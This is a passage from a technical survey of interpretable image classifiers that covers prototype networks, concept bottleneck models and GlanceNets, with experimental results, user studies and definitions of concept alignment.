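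The similarity scores dropped sharply without the compression, and different prototypes came out on top. Accuracy fell too:

| Image network | Accuracy, test images compressed as in training | Accuracy, test images uncompressed | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 35.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 36.0 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 31.5 |

The photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so the whole loss comes from the affected half, where accuracy must have fallen by roughly 60 to 70 points. Evidently the network had learned to recognise those species by their compression artefacts. The explanations showed a head next to a head, so a user would naturally have assumed that the match had something to do with heads, not compression. A designer has to suspect compression before correcting for it. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed random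 training images of every species, so that compression no longer indicated the species, the scores became much steadier, though not completely.

The mismatch also appears on unaltered photographs. Huang and colleagues used CUB's labels for the positions of 15 body parts to check whether a prototype keeps matching the same part. For every test photograph of the prototype's species, they drew a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the best match and noted which parts fell inside. They called a prototype consistent if the same part was in the box at least 80% of the time. Only 15.1% to 31.6% of ProtoPNet's prototypes were consistent, depending on the image network.

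This is a rough measure of meaning. A prototype that responded to yellow feathers anywhere on the bird would fail, although a person could easily understand it, and one that always found the head would pass regardless of what it responded to there. But the pass rate is so low that the measure's roughness probably doesn't explain most of the failures, especially since the box covers about a tenth of the image and can contain several parts, which makes the test easier to pass.

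### What people make of the explanations

None of these experiments involved users. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies, each with 50 online participants, on four kinds of visual explanation. Two of the four, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, used prototypes, which ProtoTree arranges in a decision tree. The participants were not bird experts and did not see the species names, so they had to rely on the explanations.

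In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. The explanations were not much of a safeguard against wrong predictions. With ProtoPNet, participants accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, they accepted 66.0% and 62.8%, respectively.

In a harder task, participants saw explanations for four candidate species and chose the one they thought correct. When the model was right, they chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. With a simple heatmap highlighting the pixels that mattered to an ordinary network, participants chose correctly 71.2% of the time. So the ProtoPNet explanations contain useful information, but comparison with stored examples gave no advantage over highlighting alone.

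Kim and colleagues also asked participants how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between participants' ratings and the model's scores was only 0.06. For ProtoPNet, there was no statistically significant relationship, but this is weak evidence that none exists. The reported rank correlations and p-values are consistent with about ten data points, too few to detect anything but a strong relationship.

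*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that the study by Kim and colleagues was unfair to prototypes, because people are unreliable at giving fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and because participants were not shown the similarity scores the model uses to weigh its evidence. The second point seems important, since a user who knew that one match scored 6.5 and another 0.5 could ignore the weak one. But Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because people in their pilot studies found the full versions overwhelming, so fuller explanations might help bird experts but confuse other users.

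### Describing the prototype

A single example leaves open which of its properties matters. An image patch showing a bird's red shoulder might stand for the colour red, the boundary between red and black, or the texture of the feathers. This ambiguity would remain even if people and the network agreed perfectly on how similar two images are in each of these respects.

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, proposed adding a description of what drives the match. They alter the hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture of a photograph and compute

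$$\phi = g - \hat g,$$

where $g$ is the original similarity score and $\hat g$ is the score for the same patch after the change. If turning a blue bird purple barely affects the score, hue is unimportant to that match. Averaging over the training images, with more weight on those that match the prototype well, gives a description of the prototype itself.

Some of the descriptions are surprising. One prototype showed webbed red feet, which a person might take as a sign of a swimming bird, but hue mattered far more than shape. The best-matching photographs from other species also showed red feet. Another prototype appeared to be a red eye, but it also matched birds with black eyes because it responded to dark and light stripes around the eye.

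Checking the matches this way is reasonable evidence for individual cases, but the statistical support is less clear. Nauta and colleagues say that the descriptions agree between training and test images, but they cite tiny p-values from a test in which a tiny p-value would normally indicate a difference. Their method also covers only the five properties they chose, which do not include compression artefacts. Smoothing an image to remove texture can also slightly alter its shapes.

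Later methods build the clarification into the model. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) represents a prototype with several training patches instead of one. If the patches show a wing, a tail and a breast in the same shade of blue, the user can work out that they share the colour. *LucidPPN* (2024) separates colour from shape and texture, and makes its prototypes correspond to the same body parts in every species, so a user can compare one species' head with another's. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets users mark a prototype as inconsistent and sort its patches into two groups, then splits the prototype accordingly.

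### Tying the prototype to a place

A different repair concerns the box drawn on the photograph. The score can depend on pixels well outside the box, because each patch vector comes from deep in the network, so the box can mislead readers about what determines the score. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) test this by altering only the pixels outside the box and measuring how far the box moves and how much the score falls. In one example, the score fell by 75%.

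Their remedy is to pass each training image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region masked. A penalty on the difference between the two similarity maps teaches the network to rely on the region it highlights. They also mask random rectangles in training images. This makes the box more honest, but it cannot settle what the prototype responds to inside the box. Compression artefacts, for instance, are on the bird as well as around it. (Concepts trained on labels raise the same question of location, which a later section takes up.)

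Huang and colleagues improve consistency with two changes. The first makes the deep layers preserve the spatial layout of the shallow layers, where each vector depends on a smaller area of the image. The second lets a prototype count only towards its own species, so the final layer no longer discourages it from matching a similar wing on another species. With both changes, accuracy rose and 56.5% to 72.0% of prototypes were consistent. This is a large improvement on ProtoPNet, though more than a quarter of the prototypes were still inconsistent.

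### How newer methods fare

Studies with people have had mixed results. In *Tell me why* (2025), people looked at 50 images for each prototype, chosen at random from those where the prototype had contributed to the prediction. On average, 86% of a prototype's images fitted a single category, such as "breast" or "human", and for 17 prototypes all of them did. Random images are a better test than the strongest matches because they include middling scores. One prototype responded to text in the photographs, such as a signature. It was easy to understand but had nothing to do with birds, so a user would want to know about it.

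Recognising a prototype does not necessarily help people spot errors. In *EPIC* (2025), which adds prototype explanations to already trained networks, participants were rightly confident in correct predictions but had trouble identifying wrong ones, a difficulty much like the one reported in *HIVE*. In *ProDG* (2026), where the prototypes are generated pictures, participants chose between an explanation built from the model's strongest classes and one built from random classes. They were less accurate on birds, where the classes look alike, even though random classes should be fairly easy to rule out.

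Consistency scores have not risen steadily. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reported gains of 3.8 to 9.4 percentage points over earlier methods on four image networks. *OPAL* (2026) had a consistency score of 50.5, the second highest among the methods it compared. Ranking methods across papers is unwise because the image networks and scoring procedures differ, but a score of around 50 for a strong recent method suggests that the problem is far from solved.

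A designer has to measure consistency separately rather than infer it from accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that more accurate prototype networks tended to be more consistent, but *OPAL* reports that removing two of its mechanisms left accuracy about the same while consistency and stability fell markedly. Measuring consistency requires photographs on which people have marked the parts, and of the five fine-grained data sets in *OPAL*, only CUB had them. Where such labels exist, a designer could also train the concepts on them directly.

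## Third view: concepts should predict human labels

The most direct way to give a score a meaning is to train it on labels for the concept. Koh and colleagues recommend this for fields where practitioners already share a standard set of concepts. Radiologists, for example, grade arthritis by features such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, so a designer can ask them to label each feature and train a score to match those labels. Discover-then-name names its units after training, and some of the names are wrong. The designer of a concept bottleneck model chooses each name before training, and the labels seem to determine what the name means.

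The method needs only a small change to an ordinary network. The designer resizes one layer so that it has one unit per concept, then adds a concept loss, which penalises each unit for differing from its label. Koh and colleagues used the squared difference for the x-ray concepts, which are graded. For the yes-or-no bird concepts they used cross-entropy,

$$L_C(z, c) = -c \log z - (1-c)\log(1-z),$$

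where $c$ is the label, 0 or 1, and $z$ is the score as a probability. The loss is close to zero when the score is close to the label, and grows without limit as the score approaches the wrong answer.

### Why labels seem to be enough

In *GlanceNets*, Marconato and colleagues summarise the statistical case for this approach: if the labels are unbiased, there are enough of them, and the model has enough capacity, the learned concept should match the true one. (They go on to reject the conclusion.)

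Suppose that people would answer "red shoulder" for a fraction $q$ of photographs exactly like $x$. The average concept loss on these photographs is

$$-q\log z - (1-q)\log(1-z).$$

Its derivative with respect to $z$ is zero only at $z = q$, so the best possible score is the probability that a labeller would say yes. With enough data, the average training loss is close to the average loss over all photographs from the same source, so a network with a low training loss also does well on new photographs from that source. With enough capacity, some setting of the network's weights gives $q$ for every photograph, and training can find it or come close. If the network outputs $q$ and labellers are right more often than wrong about each photograph, the rounded score is always right. For graded concepts trained with squared error, the best score is the average label, which equals the true value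 if the labellers' errors average to zero.

This argument is sound, but it only establishes what the score will be on photographs like those in the training data, not how the network computes it. The reed detector described earlier would have exactly the same concept loss as a shoulder detector, and neither more photographs from the same source nor a larger network would change that.

A low concept loss also doesn't keep other information out of the score, as Almudévar and colleagues point out. The bird models compute each score as a logit $\ell$, which becomes a probability through $1/(1+e^{-\ell})$, and in some versions $f$ receives the logit itself. For a bird with a red shoulder, a logit of 5 has a concept loss of about 0.007 and a logit of 10 a loss of about 0.00005. The network could give 5 to one red-shouldered species and 10 to another with almost no effect on the loss, and $f$ could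 use the difference to tell them apart. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that soft scores carry extra information even when $g$ never sees a task label.

Concept labels also do little to constrain the layers that produce the scores. Huang and colleagues measured how neatly a network's internal filters sort into groups that each serve one concept, on a scale from 0 to 1. Three bird models scored 0.36, 0.50 and 0.62, although all three predicted concepts with 90.6% to 91.5% accuracy. These figures come from one training run per model, and a neatly organised network could still use the wrong visual evidence.

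### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. In each, $L_{C_j}$ is the loss for concept $j$, $L_Y$ is the loss for the task label, and the sums are over the training examples $i$.

- Independent training fits $g$ to the concept labels, and separately fits $f$ to predict the task label from the true concepts:
$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}), y^{(i)}\big).$$
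- Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way, then fits $f$ to the scores that $\hat g$ produces:
$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big).$$
- Joint training fits both parts at once:
$$\hat f, \hat g = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big].$$

In independent training, $f$ learns from true concepts but receives predicted ones at test time. Sequential training avoids this mismatch by training $f$ on $g$'s predictions, so $f$ can adjust to $g$'s mistakes. Joint training also lets the task loss change the concept scores.

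The weight $\lambda$ controls how far this can go. As it approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary network. As it becomes very large, $g$ learns from the concept labels alone, as in sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose the value that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for x-rays and 0.01 for birds. The bird value is less extreme than it looks because it applies to each of 112 concept losses, giving them a combined weight of about 1.1.

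### Accuracy on x-rays and birds

The x-ray errors below are root mean square errors. The x-ray grade runs from 0 to 3, and the x-ray concepts are standardised. The bird errors are percentages of wrong answers. The ordinary network's concept errors come from linear probes.

| Model | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
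| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck reduced task accuracy on the birds but not on the x-rays, and joint training recovered most of the loss. The loss looks a little larger when measured against an ordinary network that learned the concept labels as a side task. That network got the species wrong 16.2% of the time.

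Concept labels also saved data on the x-rays, where a sequential model with about a quarter of the training set matched an ordinary network with all of it. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from linear regression. Suppose the label depends on the $d$ input variables only through $k$ concepts, and let $\rho$ be the share of the total noise variance that is in the label, with the rest in the concepts. With a great deal of data, the independent model's error above the unavoidable minimum, divided by the ordinary model's, is at most

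$$1 - \rho\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right).$$

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input variables and four times as much noise in the label as in the concepts ($\rho = 0.8$), this is about 0.21. Good concepts can therefore make the task easier to learn, but the result assumes a complete set of concepts, which designers often don't have.

The probes show that the labels changed what the networks learned. On birds, where most labels are negative, F1 is more informative than the error rate because it measures only how well a model finds the positives. It was 0.92 for the bottleneck models and 0.77 for the probes. The ordinary network may contain more concept information than a linear probe can extract. But Koh and colleagues point out that even an accurate probe would not let a user correct a concept, because it is unclear how to change the network's activations so that only that concept changes.

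They also built a harder test, TravelingBirds, by cutting the birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. In training, each species appeared in only one kind of scene, such as a forest path. At test time, they shuffled the pairing. Every bird of a species has the same concept labels in this data set, so the scene alone was enough to predict every label in training. The concept loss therefore did not penalize the network for using the scenery instead of the bird.

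The bottleneck models got 48% to 50% of species wrong on this test, compared with 63% for the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues attribute the advantage to several species sharing each concept, so each concept appears against several kinds of scene. But the concept error was about 7%, double its level on the original photographs. The concept scores probably depended partly on the background, though birds pasted onto new backgrounds may also be harder to recognise.

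### Correcting the concepts

Interventions seem to test meaning better than accuracy does. If a score stands for "bone spur", correcting a wrong value should improve the predicted grade.

On the x-rays, Koh and colleagues replaced concept scores with the radiologists' labels, starting with the concept whose correction had helped most on validation data. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the grade error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model had the lowest error, although it had done slightly worse than the others before any correction. Margeloiu and colleagues report that an independently trained $f$ had an error of 0.16 when it received all ten true concepts, compared with 0.44 when it received predicted ones.

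Corrections did not always help. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint x-ray model with $\lambda$ at 0.01 instead of 1, replacing its concept scores with the true values made its predicted grades slightly less accurate. Corrections also helped less when $f$ was a single linear layer, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. This is unfortunate, because a linear $f$ has weights that a user can read.

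On the bird data, they corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and chose the groups at random. Accuracy improved substantially only after they had corrected several groups. The independent model gained the most and the sequential model gained less. The joint model did not improve, even though it had the lowest concept error of the three, so concept accuracy was a poor guide to whether corrections would work.

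The joint model may have failed partly for a technical reason. Its $f$ receives logits, and no finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so to correct a concept, Koh and colleagues inserted the 5th or 95th percentile of its logits in the training data. When they trained a joint model whose $f$ received probabilities, corrections did help, but the species error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

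The independent model's success is weaker evidence about its concept scores than it appears. Its $f$ was trained on true concept labels, not the scores, so it would respond well to corrections even if $g$ produced nonsense. Once a user has corrected every concept, the prediction no longer depends on $g$. The joint and sequential models are a more informative test because their $f$ was trained on the scores. If $f$ does badly with true values, the scores must have differed from the true concepts in ways that $f$ relied on.

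In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) confirmed that corrections generally work best after independent training. They also found that halving the species error took 43 corrections in random order, but only 12 when they started with the concepts whose scores were closest to 0.5.

Correcting every concept reduced the error to zero on the birds but left it around 29% on SkinCon, a set of skin images with concept labels from experts. Corrections also made the sequential and joint models worse on SkinCon. Shin and colleagues suspect that SkinCon's concepts leave out information needed for the diagnosis. Their experiments with artificial data support this, since hiding half of the relevant concepts left an error of about 13% even after correcting all the others.

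### What the labels record

All of this assumes the labels are correct, but the bird labels are imprecise. Each came from a single crowdworker who was not a birding expert, and some workers marked a belly as red where others chose "rufous", a reddish brown. Taking the majority vote within each species removes such disagreements, but Koh and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores hidden body parts and differences between sexes and ages. For example, female red-winged blackbirds are streaky brown, but if most photographs of the species showed males, the majority vote would label the females as having red shoulders too.

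Shin and colleagues show how this affects a model. Most black terns in the data have black underparts, but a few have white ones. The model learned to predict black underparts for these birds too, which led it to the right species. A user who corrected the concept to match the photograph could make the species prediction wrong. In effect, the score for "black underparts" meant "belongs to a species that usually has black underparts".

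A similar confusion arises when part of the bird isn't visible in the photograph. Researchers commonly correct the concepts for that part to 0, as the appendix of Koh and colleagues also describes. But the training labels give a black tern black wings whether or not its wings are visible. Shin and colleagues made these corrections on photographs for which the model already had every concept right. The corrections should have changed nothing, but the species error rose to more than seven times its starting level.

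The x-ray labels come from radiologists, but they have gaps. Apart from joint space narrowing, radiologists assessed the concepts only in participants whose x-rays met a standard threshold for arthritis in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues, following earlier work, entered 0 for everyone else. A 0 can therefore mean that a radiologist saw no bone spur or that nobody recorded whether there was one. Most of the unassessed knees probably had no marked spurs, but whether a label is missing depends on the arthritis grade, which the model has to predict. Koh and colleagues also dropped eight of the 18 available concepts, including cysts, because they had too few positive examples.

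Better labels are hard to get. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, note that very few real data sets include concept labels, and they generate artificial data sets in which researchers can control annotation quality. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, prove how many labels are enough in one setting, but their proof applies to a dedicated estimation method, not to ordinary concept bottleneck training.

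Even careful labels record what the labellers meant by a word, and the model's user may mean something else. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato and colleagues raise this objection to labels from existing datasets, where a familiar name may have a meaning the user doesn't expect. They suggest training the model on such labels first, then adjusting it with a small number of labels from the user. This could work if the general labels contain most of the information needed to recover the user's concepts. Asking only about the concepts on which the model and the user differ would be most efficient, but nobody yet knows how to find those without a full set of the user's labels.

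## Fourth view: concepts should correspond to the factors the user has in mind

The criteria described so far can conflict. ProtoPNet's training penalises a wing prototype that also matches other species, whereas the bird labels reward a wing concept that recurs across species. Without a definition of interpretability, it is hard to say which criterion should take priority.

This is the complaint behind *GlanceNets*, in which Marconato and colleagues object that the existing heuristics rest on "unclear notions of interpretability" and have incompatible goals. They propose to settle first how a score must relate to the world for a person to understand it, and then to train for that relation. They call the relation alignment. (The word has nothing to do here with making AI systems pursue human goals.)

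### Two conditions for concept alignment

The definition assumes that a set of properties, called generative factors, determines what an image looks like. This is literally true of dSprites, where a program drew each image from a chosen shape, size, rotation and position. Factors may be correlated, but changing one must not change another. For example, red shoulders and reeds may appear together because blackbirds like marshes, but painting the shoulders black would not change the reeds.

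Nobody can observe the concepts in a user's head. Marconato and colleagues therefore make what they call a critical assumption: some of the generative factors, such as hair colour in a portrait, are ones the user understands, and these can stand in for her concepts. The model's scores are aligned with those factors if they meet two conditions:

- Disentanglement: each score depends on only one factor. If that factor stays the same, so does the score, whatever happens to the others.
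- Monotonicity: as the factor increases, the score always rises or always falls.

In symbols, $z_j = \mu_j(g_{\pi(j)})$, where $\pi(j)$ is the factor that score $j$ tracks and $\mu_j$ is a monotonic function. The order of the scores and their units don't matter, and several scores may track the same factor.

Suppose a bird's shoulder patch has redness $r$ and size $s$, both between 0 and 1, and three models score "red shoulder" as $A = 10r$, $B = 10\lvert r - 0.5\rvert$ and $C = 10\lvert r - s\rvert$.

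| Redness | Size | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 8 | 3 | 3 |

Score A meets both conditions, while score B meets only the first. Score B does not change with size, as the first two rows show, but it falls and then rises as the patch gets redder, so a user who reads a 3 cannot tell whether the patch is dull or vivid. If the final layer gave B a positive weight, very dull and very red shoulders would both count in favour of the species. Score C meets neither condition, because it changes with size and, at a fixed size, falls and then rises as redness increases.

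The reed detector from earlier fails the first condition. If someone edited the reeds out of the photograph, its score would drop even though the shoulder was as red as before. The definition covers hypothetical changes as well as the observed data, so it excludes this score, which can still have high concept accuracy.

Marconato and colleagues require monotonicity because they want the relation between factor and score to be simple, and they describe the requirement as conservative. People can understand some mixtures of factors. For example, rotating the axes of a map mixes its two coordinates, but the new ones are just as easy to use. Because it is hard to say in general which mixtures people can follow, the definition excludes all of them.

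### Measuring alignment with DCI

Checking the definition directly would mean changing one factor at a time and watching every score, which takes images made to order. Marconato and colleagues instead adapt DCI, a measure that Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018 (the letters stand for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness). It needs a test set with labels for the factors, and the calculation has four steps:

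1. Rescale all scores and factors to lie between 0 and 1, and fit a linear regression that predicts each factor from all the scores. Let $b_{ji}$ be the absolute value of the weight on score $j$ in the prediction of factor $i$.
2. Turn each score's weights into shares, $\bar b_{ji} = b_{ji} / \sum_{\ell} b_{j\ell}$.
3. Compute how evenly each score spreads its weight over the $n$ factors, using the entropy
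$$H_j = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar b_{ji} \log_n \bar b_{ji}.$$
This is 0 if the score helps to predict only one factor, and 1 if it helps equally with all of them.
4. Average the entropies, counting each score in proportion to its share $\rho_j$ of all the weight in the regression, and subtract the result from 1:
$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \sum_j \rho_j H_j.$$

Here is an invented example with three scores and two factors.

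| Score | Weight for redness | Weight for size | Shares | $H_j$ | $\rho_j$ | $\rho_j H_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The last column adds up to about 0.47, so the alignment is about 0.53. The third score is more mixed than the second, but the second causes most of the loss because the regression relies on it much more. If scores 2 and 3 helped to predict only size, the alignment would be 1. Size would then have two scores, which would lower a separate measure called completeness, but Marconato and colleagues consider such duplicates harmless because a user can trace both to the same factor.

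A tidy set of weights is not very informative if the regression predicts badly, so the paper also reports explicitness, which is 1 minus six times the mean squared error. Random guesses about a factor between 0 and 1 have an average squared error of 1/6, so explicitness is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

DCI does not match the definition exactly. A score that rises along a steep curve as the patch gets redder is aligned, but a straight line fits it imperfectly, and Marconato and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper that linear DCI cannot account for such relations. A more serious problem is that DCI depends on which factors occur together in the test data. If red shoulders and reeds always occurred together, the reed detector would predict redness just as well as a true shoulder detector and get an equally good DCI score. This can happen with ordinary photographs, but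 not with dSprites, which contains every combination of its factors.

The 2023 paper recommends measuring the two conditions separately. For disentanglement, it suggests a score that estimates how much each concept changes when the other factors are altered. For monotonicity, it suggests using a rank correlation to check whether larger changes in a factor go with larger changes in the scores. These measures are closer to the definition, but they require images in which the factors have been varied one by one, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts.

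### How a GlanceNet works

A GlanceNet is a concept bottleneck model built around a variational autoencoder. Its encoder gives a mean and a variance for each variable, whereas the encoder in a self-explaining network gives a single value. During training, the decoder rebuilds the image from values drawn at random from the distributions defined by these means and variances. To classify an image, the network uses the means.

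The encoder's variables fall into two groups. The interpretable variables are the concept scores, and a linear layer predicts the task label from them alone. Only the decoder uses the opaque variables, which are needed because a portrait contains much that no named concept covers, such as the background. If the decoder received only the concept scores, training the model to reconstruct the image would make the scores encode some of this extra detail.

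Training minimises four terms,

$$L = L_{\text{image}} + \lambda L_Y + \beta L_{\text{prior}} + \gamma L_C,$$

where $\lambda$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set their relative strengths. The first term is the error in the rebuilt image, and the second is the error on the task label. The third measures how far the encoder's distributions are from a simple reference distribution, which has one bell-shaped cluster for each class, and Marconato and colleagues include it to encourage disentanglement. The fourth is the concept loss, the same cross-entropy that ordinary bottleneck models use. An image without concept labels still contributes to the first three terms.

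Researchers who train such autoencoders without labels often raise $\beta$ well above 1 to get disentangled variables. Marconato and colleagues, who used concept labels, got the best alignment with $\beta$ at about 1, the setting of an ordinary variational autoencoder. This suggests that much of the alignment comes from the labels.

The decoder also gives users a way to look at a concept. They can move one score up or down, hold the others still, and see what the decoder draws. In a GlanceNet trained on CelebA with all the labels, most concepts changed the face as their names suggested. Marconato and colleagues left out "bald" and "wearing hat" because the decoder failed to draw them faithfully. (GlanceNets can also reject images unlike those in the training data, which matters for leakage, the subject of a later section.)

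### The alignment experiment

Marconato and colleagues compared GlanceNets with ordinary concept bottleneck models on dSprites, CelebA and MPI3D. MPI3D consists of rendered images of a robot arm holding an object. The images vary in the object's colour, shape and size, the camera height, the background colour and the position of the arm. Both kinds of model had the same encoder and number of scores. On each data set, the researchers labelled the concepts in five different proportions of the training images, from 1% to 100%, which makes 15 comparisons.

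The task labels were artificial. For dSprites, a random linear rule on the shape's size, rotation and position divided the images into two balanced classes. For MPI3D and CelebA, a clustering algorithm sorted the images by their factors, into ten groups for MPI3D and four for CelebA, and the models had to predict the group. For CelebA, the researchers used only the ten attributes that ordinary bottleneck models fit well, such as "eyeglasses" and "smiling".

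GlanceNets were better aligned in 13 of the 15 comparisons, and task accuracy was comparable in 14. The difference in alignment reached 15% on dSprites and was at least 8% on MPI3D. On CelebA it was almost 8% when every image had concept labels. The two comparisons in which GlanceNets were not better aligned were both on CelebA with few labels. With 1% of images labelled, neither model matched the factors well.

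The most interesting result about what learned concepts mean is in an appendix. On CelebA, the two kinds of model had almost the same concept accuracy but different alignment. So two models can agree with the labels about equally often while one mixes its concepts more, as we would expect from the derivation of the concept loss in the previous section.

The experiment is less informative about why GlanceNets do better. In the main comparison, the models had as many variables as labelled factors and therefore no opaque variables, so the improvement must have come from the autoencoder and its reference distribution. In another test, on CelebA, adding ten opaque variables improved alignment. A version with 30 did particularly well, but it also had an extra penalty on dependence between variables, so it is unclear how much the opaque variables contributed to its result.

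The comparison also covered only jointly trained bottleneck models. Marconato and colleagues left out sequential training because it seemed to improve neither accuracy nor leakage. This omission is unfortunate because the task loss cannot change the concept scores in a sequential model, so that model might have been better aligned.

On dSprites and MPI3D, both kinds of model reached very high alignment with 1% of the images labelled, though for dSprites that is still about 5,900 training images. Both datasets are also unusually favourable because they cover practically every combination of factors. On CelebA, which lacks this coverage, more labels continued to help.

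### The name-transfer game

*GlanceNets* uses factors in the world as a substitute for the user's concepts. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato and colleagues distinguish the factors from the concepts. The model turns an image into scores, while a person sees the image in terms of her own concepts, which need not match the factors. A colour-blind person cannot distinguish some of the wavelengths that shaped the image. Few people understand the biological processes that make an apple look ripe, but nearly everyone can see that it is red.

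A user understands her own concepts by definition, so she will understand the model's scores if she can apply the names of those concepts to them. Marconato and colleagues describe this as a game. The user has a panel of knobs, each of which controls one property of the image, and a display of the model's scores. She turns a knob, sees which score changes, and gives that score the knob's name.

Both conditions for alignment make the game easier. Score A from the earlier table rises when the user turns up the redness and doesn't change when she turns the size knob, so she can safely call it "redness". Score B changes with the redness knob, but it falls and then rises, so she would not know what a given value meant. Score C changes with both knobs, so she would struggle to name it.

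Real scores are noisy, so the 2023 definition allows for some randomness. It writes each score as

$$z_j = \mu_j(g_{\pi(j)}, N_j),$$

where $N_j$ is noise unrelated to anything else, and requires only that the score's average rise or fall steadily with the factor. The scores in a bottleneck model have names from the start, but the game is still useful as a check. The user can turn the knob for "red shoulder" and see whether the score with that name is the one that moves.

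The factors in a photograph can't be adjusted directly, so in practice someone has to collect or construct images with known concepts, feed them to the model and look for matches. In collected images, the reeds may appear together with the shoulders, so the match may be wrong for the same reason that DCI is unreliable on such data. Constructed or edited images are better for this purpose but harder to make.

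### Groups of related concepts

The basic definition is too strict for some scores that people understand well. Suppose an object is 3 units to the right of the origin and 4 units above it. A model could store its position as a distance of 5 and an angle of about 53 degrees. If the object moves to the right, both scores change, so neither tracks horizontal position alone. Yet anyone who knows polar coordinates can convert between the two descriptions. The definition also doesn't fit categorical factors. The shapes in dSprites, for example, have no natural order, so a score can't be monotonic in "shape" as a whole, and models usually have a separate score for each shape.

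Marconato and colleagues therefore let the user's concepts form groups, or blocks. Each block of scores must depend on only one block of concepts, but concepts within a block may mix if the mixing is reversible and a person can follow it. For example, horizontal and vertical position can share a block. "Nose shape" and "sky colour" should be in separate blocks, because otherwise a change in the sky could alter a score that seemed to describe the nose, and the user would have no idea why.

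This relaxation is sensible, but it makes part of the definition hard to apply, because there is no mathematical test for whether a person can follow the mixing. Some distortions of a two-dimensional position are reversible but still very hard to follow, and what counts as hard depends on the person. Marconato and colleagues suggest user studies to find out, and concede that no uniquely accepted definition is in sight. They criticise other criteria for relying on unclear notions of interpretability, but their own definition also relies on one once concepts can mix.

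They also extend the definition to concepts that cause one another. For example, heating metal changes its colour, so a user would not accept a score as "temperature" if raising the metal's temperature in the image did not change the colour score. Alignment between blocks guarantees that the scores respond properly to such changes, because each score follows its own concept and the concepts affect each other.

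But this holds only when the change happens in the image. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the model has no link from its temperature score to its colour score. If the user changes the temperature score itself, the colour score stays the same, even though she knows that metal changes colour when heated. The usual intervention on a concept bottleneck model has the same limitation, since it replaces only the scores that the user corrects. Even with perfectly aligned concepts, she may have to work out for herself how her correction should change the other scores.

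### Whose factors, and whose labels?

On dSprites, it is easy to accept that some factors can stand for the user's concepts, because a program drew each image from the properties used as labels and everyone understands size and position. CelebA's labels, such as "smiling" and "no beard", instead describe photographs that already existed, and Marconato and colleagues note that these labels do not fully determine what an image contains. The "factors" for real photographs are therefore human labels again, with all the weaknesses described in the previous section. The fourth view still improves on the third because it sets a stricter standard for how the scores should relate to those labels.

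The basic definition assumes that concepts can change separately, but real concepts, such as "black wing" and "dark wing", often cannot. *GlanceNets* lists this as a limitation, though it also reports that the method worked in one experiment where the assumption failed. Marconato and colleagues were more cautious about their method in 2023, writing that GlanceNets are insufficient for such concepts and that no existing measure of alignment suits them.

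Users also differ in which concepts they understand. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which means nothing to most patients. The same scores can align with one person's concepts but not another's, so it makes little sense to call a model interpretable without saying for whom. Marconato and colleagues designed GlanceNets to align with generative factors rather than any particular person's concepts, and they regard this as one of the model's two major downsides.

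Marconato and colleagues point out that alignment doesn't guarantee understanding, because a user who is inattentive, confused or overloaded with information may misread an explanation built from aligned concepts. They also say that perfect alignment isn't strictly necessary. People communicate successfully without agreeing exactly on what their words mean, and a model that sorts apples can represent "blue" poorly without misleading anyone. The amount of misalignment that is tolerable depends on the application, and nobody has yet determined that amount for a real one.

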